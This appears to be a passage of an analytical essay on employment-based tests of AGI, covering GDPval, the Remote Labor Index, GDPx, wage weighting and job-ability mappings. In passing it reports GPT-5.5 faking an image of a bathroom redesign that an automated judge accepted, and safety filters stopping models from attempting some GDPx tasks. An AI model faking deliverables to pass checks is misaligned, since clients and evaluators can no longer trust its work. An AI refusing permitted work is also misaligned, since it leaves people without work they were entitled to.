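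These figures add ties to wins, whereas OpenAI's charter requires systems to "outperform" humans. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes on its page for the benchmark that the public leaderboard reports the win rate separately. Adding ties also means that a model level with the experts scores above 50 percent. If 10 percent of comparisons are ties and the model and the experts each win half of the rest, the model scores 55 percent. At 84.9 percent the model is well ahead on these tasks, because the experts won only 15.1 percent of comparisons.

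GPT-5.5 would be behind the experts only if ties made up more than about 70 percent of all comparisons.

The comparison also uses experts who worked without AI, as few professionals still do. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) collected a second set of deliverables from experts who used AI. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, matched or beat these about half as often as it did those of unaided experts.

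Since April 2026 the published results have mostly compared models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), released in July, reported results on GDPval-AA, a version of the test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It uses Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5's 266-point lead over GPT-5.5 means it would win about 82 percent of their comparisons. Models clearly kept improving after April, but the ratings do not show how they compare with a human accountant.

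In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as the likely onset of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) takes its title from the words the company's president, Greg Brockman, used to end the press briefing. It sets the claim beside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own test of such work, GDPval, but the announcement gave no GDPval score to support the claim (EconoTimes, 2026). In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA from its main index of model ability.

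AI models looked less capable when tested at a real workplace than they do on GDPval. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. One research group is a very small sample of the economy, but the models included two of the strongest available, both newer than any model with a published GDPval score against human experts.

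### Weights inside the score

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by how much money they account for, but didn't weight them that way. The headline score is a share of all deliverables, and each occupation supplies five of the 220 tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers. Nilsson's fraction of jobs also counts each job equally, but uses a much longer list.

Zeinali and colleagues weighted the same 220 tasks to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. They weighted each occupation by its sector's share of GDP and by the occupation's share of employment within that sector. They valued a successful deliverable at the expert's working time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, and an unsuccessful one at zero.

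The weights exclude wages, which would otherwise be counted twice. If two occupations have equal numbers of workers and one pays three times as much, an hour of successful work in that occupation is already worth three times as much. Also weighting occupations by their total wages would make it count nine times as much.

GLM 5.2's strongest job category depended on the measure. The model matched or beat the experts most often in personal care and service, a category that includes concierges, but it produced the most net dollar value per task in architecture and engineering.

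### Choosing jobs by what AI can earn

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that get a high return on the most capable models. Their benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance.

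When GDPx came out in early November 2026, the best model scored 12 percent, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 percent on GDPval, which also includes lawyers and financial analysts, so scope is not the main reason for the gap. Kan and colleagues wanted GDPx to have tasks that current models would usually fail. Safety filters also lowered some scores by stopping certain models from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment.

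This way of choosing jobs makes sense for an AI company or its investors, but it takes "important" to mean important to the sellers of AI, which differs from Nilsson's question. Two of the eleven fields, making AI systems safe and using AI to improve AI, employ very few people. A system could score perfectly on GDPx and still be unable to do most of the jobs in any town.

### Hiring, profit and the $100 billion clause

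Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" in a 2025 interview on *Lenny's Podcast*. An employer takes on an agent for a month or three months, then decides whether to hire it. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. Mann would repeat the test over a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. He would call AI transformative once it passes for about half of "money-weighted jobs."

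A trial of several months includes things that GDPval leaves out, such as vague instructions, colleagues and the consequences of earlier mistakes. It also follows Nilsson in judging the machine by the job. But the threshold has the same weakness as wage weights. In the economy of 100 workers, a system that could only program and practice law would pass Mann's test at 57 percent and be classed as transformative, even if no machine could clean a room. That may be acceptable for Mann's purpose, because "transformative" describes an effect on the economy and not a range of abilities.

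Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposes a "Modern Turing Test" of whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) groups this test with Nilsson's test and OpenAI's charter as definitions that rest on economic value. Suleyman's test needs neither graders nor a list of jobs. To pass honestly, a system might have to do a fair range of work, such as finding a product, negotiating with a factory, designing advertisements and dealing with customers.

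Luck is a serious problem for this test, however. A program with no intelligence could stake the whole $100,000 on a fair bet that returns $1 million, and it would win one time in ten. The tester would have to run many trials and rule out gambling and fraud. Many capable people would also fail, since an excellent nurse or teacher may have no talent for business.

In December 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI when it developed systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. Under new terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

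A profit threshold is useful in a contract because accountants can easily check it, but it is a poor measure of what machines can do. A company can make large profits without human-level AI, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, did in 2024, when it made about $100 billion, largely from advertising. Profit can also understate what machines can do. If five companies sold equally good AI lawyers, competition would push the price down toward the cost of running them. Machines might then do all the legal work in the country while their makers earned very little. The wage bill that the machines replaced would be a much better guide to how much work they did.

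### Whether pay measures importance

All these tests treat money as a sign of importance, and critics object that it often isn't. Pay depends on how scarce a skill is, how strong a union is, whether the law requires a license and how rich the customers are. A care aide who moves from a poor family to a wealthy one may earn more for the same work.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart go further, arguing that OpenAI's definition involves the assumption that other kinds of work are less valuable, a point they credit to Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. This assumption is a judgment about what ought to matter, so no measurement can settle it. Morris and her colleagues want AGI benchmarks to include things people value beyond economic value, even if those are harder to quantify or automate.

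The claim about OpenAI's definition is too strong if taken literally, because somebody can measure economically valuable work without thinking that other work is worth less. The claim is more convincing when the measure becomes a goal. OpenAI's charter uses the definition to say what the company is trying to build, and a company that aims at high-wage work will probably put less effort into machines that help care aides.

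Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe a "goal lottery" in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit. One of their examples is defining AGI by economic value. Companies have an incentive to work on whatever pays, but that doesn't show that the goal is a good one for science or society.

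This criticism applies less to Nilsson's test than the 2024 paper suggests. His list leaves out unpaid work, but every job on it counts equally, so well-paid work counts for more only if a tester weights jobs by pay.

### The case for weighting by money

Defenders of money weights can reply that money is the right unit for testers who want to know about economic effects. In the economy of 100 workers, employers would save $3.45 million a year if a free machine replaced the programmers and lawyers, and $800,000 if it replaced the care aides. These figures estimate savings in labor costs, not the moral worth of the workers or their work.

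Economic theory supports the reply for small changes. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output in proportion to the industry's sales relative to GDP. The matching weight for an occupation is its share of income. In the invented economy, if all income is wages, making programmers 1 percent more productive raises output by about 0.32 percent, and doing the same for care aides raises it by about 0.13 percent. This holds no matter how much other work depends on the occupation.

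But replacing a whole occupation is a large change. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that Hulten's rule can fail badly for large changes, especially when industries cannot easily do without one another's products. If programming became free, the economy would soon have all the software it could use, while cleaning and care would cost as much as before, so the 32 percent weight would overstate the gain. And if all the care aides disappeared, their 13 percent weight would understate the loss. Money weights are therefore most reliable for forecasting AI's early effects and less reliable once machines can do most work.

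So far, little evidence shows whether such tests predict real economic behavior. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared GDPval gains with changes in how much business users relied on the company's most capable models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of those models faster, though use measures adoption rather than capability. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. That would explain about 12 percent of the variation between departments, and with only 19 departments, a correlation this size could easily arise by chance.

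Weighting jobs by wages has a more basic flaw when the goal is to judge human-level intelligence, as Nilsson's was. Employers pay extra for skills that few people have, so jobs tend to pay badly if they rely on abilities nearly everyone has, such as carrying laundry upstairs, recognizing that a child is frightened or tidying an unfamiliar room. Wage weights therefore count the most widely shared human abilities least, including several that engineers have found very hard to build into machines.

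## Jobs that can be done at a computer

Many testers cover only jobs that people can do at a computer, which avoids physical challenges such as handling laundry and working in unfamiliar rooms. This scope suits language models, which take in and produce files, and it avoids the cost of building a robot.

### Remote, digital and non-physical jobs

The scope has at least three versions, and they don't cover the same jobs:

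- Remote jobs are those that a person could do entirely from home.
- Digital jobs consist mostly of work with files and software, wherever the worker sits.
- Non-physical jobs involve little lifting, handling or moving about, with or without a computer.

A proofreader's job is digital, remote and non-physical. A programmer who is allowed to work only inside a secure government building has a digital job but not a remote one. A marriage counselor who sees couples by video has a remote, non-physical job, but little of it involves files. A hotel receptionist does little physical work but has to be at the desk when guests arrive.

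Testers define computer-based jobs loosely. OpenAI's filter for mainly digital occupations let registered nurses into GDPval, although they could hardly do their whole job from home. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, explain that a language model sorted O*NET tasks into primarily physical and primarily digital ones. Explaining a diagnosis at a bedside is neither, but the model would have to choose one.

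Another version covers only computer tasks, not whole jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. By that standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in November 2026. He noted that his definition excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people. It also excludes most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve.

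### How much work is remote

The best-known estimate dates from the start of the pandemic, when economists wanted to know who could keep working during a lockdown. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET's surveys to classify every US occupation. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most of its workers were outdoors every day, or if handling objects or serving the public was very important. They counted the rest as remote.

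By this method, people could do 37 percent of US jobs entirely at home, and those jobs paid 46 percent of all wages. On average, then, they paid about 45 percent more than other jobs. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman see 37 percent as an upper bound.

A system that did every remote job perfectly and nothing else would therefore fall short of "most" work, whether the tester counted workers or wages. It would cover even less of the work in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that a smaller share of jobs could be done remotely where incomes were lower.

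The wage share is also a poor measure of how much remote workers could produce by themselves. CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home* warns that remote and on-site jobs probably depend on each other. For example, an architect who draws plans at home still needs workers on site to construct the building.

Later surveys mostly measure how much people actually work from home, not how many jobs could be done there. José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, who survey American workers every month, have estimated that roughly a quarter of paid days have been worked from home since 2023. No estimate for digital or non-physical jobs is as widely used as the 37 percent estimate for remote jobs. The non-physical share is probably larger than the remote share, because it includes receptionists, bank tellers and others who have to be present but do little physical work.

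### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of remote work built mostly from projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed the test with Scale AI, a data company. Scale AI chose freelance work because it shows most clearly what AI agents can do on their own.

The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 apiece. After checking 550 projects, they kept 240 in 23 categories. Upwork freelancers supplied 207 of these, and the rest came from less common kinds of digital work.

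Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One brief calls for a 3D model of earbuds and five short animations of their features. Others call for a bathroom redesign, a browser game and a dashboard of happiness around the world. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, close to the average for a random sample of Upwork jobs. The median project took 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

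What the researchers left out matters as much as what they kept. They excluded:

- physical work, such as local photography
- work that needs a team or conversations with the client, such as project management and tutoring
- work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking
- products that graders can't open in a web browser, such as desktop software
- most legal work, because the files contain personal information
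- content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of the projects

Leaving out writing makes sense for tracking progress, since researchers learn little about new models from easy projects. But it means the score isn't the share of remote work that AI can do. Suppose a model succeeds on 6 percent of the index's projects and would succeed on 80 percent of writing projects. If writing made up a quarter of the list, the model's score would rise to about 25 percent.

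Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's, and the majority decides whether the AI succeeded. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but nearly all the work failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two graders who each rejected 97 percent of the work at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the grading was accurate. They reviewed every success, and when two of them regraded 50 random projects, they found no good work that the evaluators had rejected.

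### From 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1 percent, and GPT-5 reached 1.7 percent. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 36 percent. Some agents submitted corrupted files, and one submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

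Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The previous record was 4.17 percent. Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1 percent because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains. Scale Labs' public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, later listed 15.8 percent. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the best current rate may well be higher.

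Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. In 2025, many agents had an hour per project and little professional software, and Brand and Burnham suspected that the scores understated what the models could do. In 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. The published scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

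Even so, Fable 5 failed more than four in five projects. The Center shows three of Fable 5's deliverables, including an engagement ring with crudely rounded prongs, and says none would pass as finished work.

### Why office tests give much higher scores

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the experts on 84.9 percent of GDPval's tasks but on only 6.3 percent of the index's projects. The gap could come from differences in the kinds of work, the length of the tasks or the strictness of the grading.

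Brand and Burnham compared both tests with APEX-Agents, a set of office tasks from the company Mercor. The scores below are the best as of February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly visual and audio projects | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Source of tasks | Mostly real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
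| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Graders | People, using a professional's work | People, using a professional's work | AI, using a checklist |
| Best score | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Length probably explains little of the gap, even though the index's projects take about four times as long as GDPval's. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its projects by how long they took a professional, success rates did not fall as the work got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, yet they fail at work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game.

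Differences in grading can't explain much of the gap with GDPval either. In both tests, people compare the AI's work with a professional's, and a tie counts as a success. The index also requires that a client be willing to accept the work, but work as good as the professional's should usually meet that condition.

AI graders can pass work that people would reject. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer ones. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now gives a top score of 75.5 percent on APEX-Agents. An AI grader may also have raised scores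 there, though law and banking answers are easier to check against a list of facts.

Partial credit can also make a score look better, because a model that does two-thirds of every assignment well may not have finished any of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on their research group's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, but in the later round that Hong reported, no model met the group's standard for an employee.

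The difference in the kinds of work is probably the main reason for the gap between GDPval and the index. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents and spreadsheets, while the index's projects often end in a video, a building plan or a 3D model, and the agent has to look at what it has made and fix it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't do this. The early successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for charts. Working on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop and some other standard programs, may also have held agents back.

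A researcher could check this explanation by comparing results within one occupation. GDPval includes film and video editors, and the index includes video projects. If the same graders applied one standard to both sets of video tasks and a model still did much better on GDPval's, the choice of jobs could not be the whole explanation.

Brand and Burnham caution that even a very high score on any of the three tests would not mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks come with clear instructions and don't depend on what else is happening in the business. Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend less time doing such tasks themselves and more time delegating and checking them, as programmers already do.

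### A forecast for non-physical occupations

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is broader than any of these tests. It requires AI to match the top tenth of workers in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes counselors, negotiators and managers whose work is mostly talking. It covers a lawyer's argument in court, though not the trip to the courthouse.

In the spring 2026 survey, the experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047.

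Both dates leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Someone who held all the experts' median views would give it a 40 percent chance of happening by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057.

Only six months after the survey, Mollick thought that AI had almost reached his version of AGI. Newer models explain some of the difference, but the definitions also differ a great deal. A system can match most experts at most computer tasks and still negotiate poorly, and falling short in one occupation that requires negotiation is enough to fail the Institute's test.

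### Whether to leave out physical jobs

People who leave out physical jobs argue that the test is meant to measure intelligence. Stephen Hawking could not have worked as a dishwasher, and nobody took this as evidence about his intelligence. A machine might likewise know exactly how to repair a roof but have no body that can climb a ladder. If it failed the test for that reason, the result would reflect the limits of its hardware, such as batteries and grippers.

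Mazeika and colleagues give another reason why testing only computer work might be enough. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, and had not just been trained to pass the test, would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills. Unlike farm machinery, it could then take up new jobs as they appeared.

The main objection is that physical work takes intelligence too. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Cars, for example, have had motors for well over a century, but engineers working on self-driving cars spent decades getting them to recognize a cyclist and guess what the cyclist would do next. Yet a test limited to computer jobs leaves out taxi drivers as well as roofers.

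Leaving out physical work also excludes most workers. Dingel and Neiman estimate that at least 63 percent of US jobs need someone on site, though for some the reason is contact with the public rather than physical work. Many desk jobs also include physical tasks. Library assistants shelve books, and paralegals carry exhibits to court. If a test ignores these tasks, a machine can get full marks for a job that it can only partly do.

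Testers could check whether a robot fails at a job because of its AI or its body by having a trained person operate it, seeing only what its cameras show. If the operator can clean a hotel room with the robot and the AI can't, the AI is at fault. If the operator can't either, the robot's body is at fault, and the trial doesn't measure the AI's ability. Testers could then leave out only the jobs that human operators can't do with the robot, which would keep far more physical work on the list than excluding all of it.

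### Robots in paid work

Robots already do some physical jobs. Robotaxis, for example, carry paying passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel. The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes a warning from Uber that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run.

Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model for controlling robots, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), along with a trial on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. One AI model tracked the overall job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot worked without human control and succeeded 96 percent of the time, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini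 Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. It adds that the companies did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line moved.

Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the work would meet a factory's standards. If 96 percent is the success rate for each bracket, only about 44 percent of 20-bracket containers would have no mistakes. If it is the rate for whole containers, one in 25 would have a mistake. A factory could accept either rate if it still paid a person to check the containers.

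The robot also needed extra training for this task. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said a few weeks of it had improved the model markedly and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line. A new employee could probably learn to sort brackets in a morning, but a few weeks is not long for a robot whose training may later be copied to thousands of others.

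The same model was much less reliable at some other tasks. DeepMind tried it on more than 200, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives results for three. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts (up from 0 for the previous model), took a mug off a hook and set it on a table in 75 percent (up from 29), and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent (up from 0). Of the jobs in Nilsson's sample, the robot can now do part of a hand packer's job, but it fails at sweeping too often to work as a housekeeping cleaner in a hotel.

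## Which abilities jobs require, and which they leave untested

A robot that sorts metal brackets reliably may still fail at sweeping a floor, so success at one job can be a poor guide to success at another. One of the main objections to the employment test extends this doubt to many jobs at once:

1. A job uses only some human abilities.
2. Doing a job shows only the abilities that the job uses.
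3. So a machine could do jobs well without having general intelligence.

### How strong each step is

The first premise is true, but jobs use more abilities than their descriptions suggest. Most tests for human workers, like the truck license exam, leave out some abilities that people are assumed to have. The OECD's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter on how to test AI systems, gives the example of understanding an order from the boss. Even a hand packer must follow spoken instructions, notice a crushed box and remember which pallet goes on which truck.

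The second premise can be wrong in two ways. A machine's success at a job shows less than the premise implies if the machine uses a method that people don't. It could show more if mental abilities go together in machines, as they tend to in people. An employer who sees that a paralegal writes clear memos can reasonably guess that she could learn to plan a conference. The main disagreement is over whether a similar guess is reasonable for machines.

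The conclusion follows only if general intelligence includes an ability that the jobs don't test, and not every missing ability matters. A machine with no sense of smell could not be a perfumer, but that would be a weak reason to deny that it has general intelligence. An inability to learn anything new would be a much stronger reason.

The number of jobs the machine can do also matters. Adding a job to a test never reduces its coverage, the share of human abilities that the jobs require, so the objection is strongest against a test of one job and weakest against a test of all jobs.

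### Three jobs and four abilities

Suppose human intelligence consisted of only four abilities: language, handling objects, understanding people, and learning over months. A tester gives an AI three jobs: translating instruction manuals, picking items off warehouse shelves as a screen directs, and counseling a couple for an hour. No trial lasts longer than a day, and the AI's developers have trained it beforehand.

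| Job | Language | Handling objects | Understanding people | Learning over months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Warehouse picker | No | Yes | No | No |
| Counselor | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A machine that passes as a translator and a picker has done two of the three jobs, which is "most" of them, without any understanding of people. Those two jobs cover 50 percent of the abilities. The translator and counselor also cover 50 percent, because both use language. The picker and counselor cover 75 percent, and adding the translator doesn't raise that figure. Two machines can therefore have the same score even though one has shown more abilities, and even a perfect score doesn't show that a machine can learn over months.

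That fourth ability is missing because the trials are short. A counselor who sees the same couple for a year has to remember what they said months earlier and change approach if the current one isn't working. A year-long trial would test this, and Ben Mann's proposed trial of one to three months would test some of it. Tests like GDPval can't test it because they give the model only one attempt at each deliverable.

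When a test covers a longer list of jobs, the pass mark matters as much as the choice of jobs. A machine that lacks an ability required by 30 percent of jobs can still do the other 70 percent. A pass mark of "most" therefore guarantees only the abilities that at least half of jobs require, while a mark of more than 90 percent guarantees those that at least a tenth require.

Requiring every job guarantees any ability that at least one job needs. It can't help with abilities that no job needs.

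### How researchers link jobs to abilities

To calculate coverage for real jobs, a tester needs data on which jobs use which abilities. The usual starting point is O*NET, which rates the importance of every ability to each occupation from 1 to 5. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) lists the 52 abilities in a recent O*NET release, grouped as cognitive, physical, psychomotor (such as finger dexterity) and sensory. Home health aides and engine assemblers, for example, both need "problem sensitivity," the cognitive ability to tell when something is wrong or likely to go wrong.

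None of O*NET's four groups of abilities is social. O*NET lists "social perceptiveness" as a skill instead. A tester who calculated coverage from the ability ratings alone would therefore miss one of the four abilities in the example above, and would not notice if a machine could not understand people.

Several research groups have used abilities to relate AI to work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) describes how Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked AI's benchmark results to the abilities each occupation requires. When Felten's team later applied the method to language models, they found that cognitive occupations involving a lot of language were the most exposed.

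*Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) links jobs to AI benchmarks in more detail. It connects 59 general work tasks, such as reading letters or lifting people, to 328 benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities drawn from psychology, animal research and AI. These abilities include memory, navigation, planning, communication, visual processing and understanding other minds. The paper uses two European and international worker surveys and O*NET to measure how much each of 119 occupations involves each task.

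Researchers from several disciplines went through every pair of task and ability and marked those where the ability was "absolutely necessary" for the task. They repeated the exercise to bring their answers closer together, then recorded the share of researchers who had marked each pair. AI specialists did the same for the benchmarks.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues calculated how much a job requires each ability by multiplying the intensity of each task by the ability's share in that task, then adding the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a job involves advising people at an intensity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and advising needs communication and planning equally. Each ability then gets 0.4. If the job also involves writing letters at an intensity of 0.5, and writing letters needs only communication, the total for communication rises to 0.9.

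*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mapping at greater length. Unlike matching tasks directly to benchmarks, this mapping also works for tasks nobody has built an AI product for, as long as some benchmark uses the same abilities.

The 2020 mapping, however, measures research effort rather than how well AI performs. Scores in a video game and in translation have no common unit, so the researchers counted how many documents in an archive of AI news and papers mentioned each benchmark from 2008 to 2018. Research effort correlated very little with what the jobs required.

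### The abilities that jobs use most and least

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked closely at nine occupations, including office clerks, doctors, and mining and construction laborers. Seeing, hearing, and moving and handling things generally ranked near the bottom for all nine.

The "absolutely necessary" rule partly explains this strange result for construction laborers, because it undercounts any ability that has a substitute. As Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out, blind people can read a manual in Braille, so reading a manual does not strictly require sight. It doesn't require touch either, because most people read by sight. The rule therefore leaves out both senses, although a person with neither could not read a manual.

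A newer study, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026), asked workers which abilities they use. It analyzed answers from 410 people in six kinds of work, including warehousing, programming and hospitality. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job, such as checking documents or building rapport. For each activity, they designed an imaginary robot helper by picking, from a list of 18, the five mental abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

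Five abilities got the most points in nearly every activity:

- planning
- knowledge of facts
- working memory, or holding several pieces of information in mind
- language
- memory for learned skills

Differences between kinds of work were small. Warehouse workers gave 2.1 points more than the average to spatial reasoning, and hospitality and sales workers gave 1.7 points more to reasoning about what others want and believe.

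If most jobs share a core of abilities, the first few jobs on a list cover many of the abilities that the whole list covers. A fortieth desk job would add almost nothing, but a job that requires abilities outside that core, such as roofing or counseling, could add a lot. A tester who can include only 20 jobs should choose jobs that require different abilities.

Workers rarely chose spatial reasoning, metacognition (judging your own thinking and performance) or object permanence (knowing that things still exist when you can't see them). Yet a warehouse picker needs object permanence to keep track of items in closed boxes. Prunty and colleagues think people overlook such abilities because they use them automatically, and the limit of five abilities per activity made this worse.

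The study also estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from their answers to about 19,500 text questions. None of the six is among the strongest models available today. On average, they were weakest at object permanence. A test that weighted abilities by how often workers pick them would give object permanence very little weight.

### Other limits of the ratings

Importance ratings don't measure how much of an ability a job needs. Language is important to both receptionists and lawyers, but a machine with only a receptionist's command of language would fail as a lawyer. Prunty and colleagues want experts to rate how demanding the work is, on the same scale used for the test questions.

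The sample also has gaps. The six kinds of work correspond to departments in a company that makes products, so farms, hospitals and schools are missing. Only 70 of the 410 people worked in warehousing, manufacturing, maintenance or repair.

Grouping abilities for machines is also difficult. The OECD chapter warns that two quite different abilities can look like one in a study of people, because people who have one usually have the other. A machine might have only one of them.

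A tester who can measure only some of the abilities a job requires should at least say which parts of the job are untested. *Mindspeller Neuroprofiling* (2026) describes a company that suggests occupations to people and can measure 23 abilities. The company leaves out an occupation if the unmeasured requirements could make readers overestimate what the results show. For trades, it reports only how well a person's mental abilities match the job, and does not claim that the person is ready to do it. AI companies could do the same, for example by reporting a score on "a lawyer's written work" instead of on "law."

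### Redesigning the work

All these ratings describe what a job requires of a person. A machine may not need the same abilities, especially if someone changes the job to suit it.

In 1958, Allen Newell and his colleagues suggested that a good chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. But they cautioned, in a passage MIRI quotes, that there might be a trick to chess, something that is to human thinking "as the wheel to the human leg." The comparison also suits work in general. Wheels are much faster than legs on a smooth surface, so people built roads instead of carts that could walk.

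In the same 2013 MIRI article, Luke Muehlhauser imagined that an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken a driverless car as capable as Google's to mean that AGI had arrived. But Google's engineers had used what he called "cheats," such as mapping roads in great detail before the car drove on them. A detailed map gives the car much of the information that a person driving through a strange town has to work out, such as where the lanes go and which traffic light applies to them.

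Such a car can do the job on mapped roads, so it passes Nilsson's test for that part of a driver's work. Passing is weaker evidence that the car can make sense of an unfamiliar place. "Cheat" is a harsh word for this, because human drivers also use maps. The OECD chapter argues that people should take tests with the tools they normally use, as students do when an exam allows calculators. A fair test can let machines use their tools too, but the tester should then credit the result to the machine and its tools together.

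Software tools can supply an ability in the same way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a program that tracks things in the background, which in effect gives a model object permanence. The model may do the job well with this help but fail without it.

In other cases, people make up for what the machine can't do. The OECD chapter describes how they take on small new tasks, sometimes without pay, so that an automated system can work. When restaurant customers order on their phones, they do part of the waiter's job. A tester who sees the correct orders reach the kitchen might conclude that the software can understand a mumbled request for no onions, when the customer actually had to find and press a button for it.

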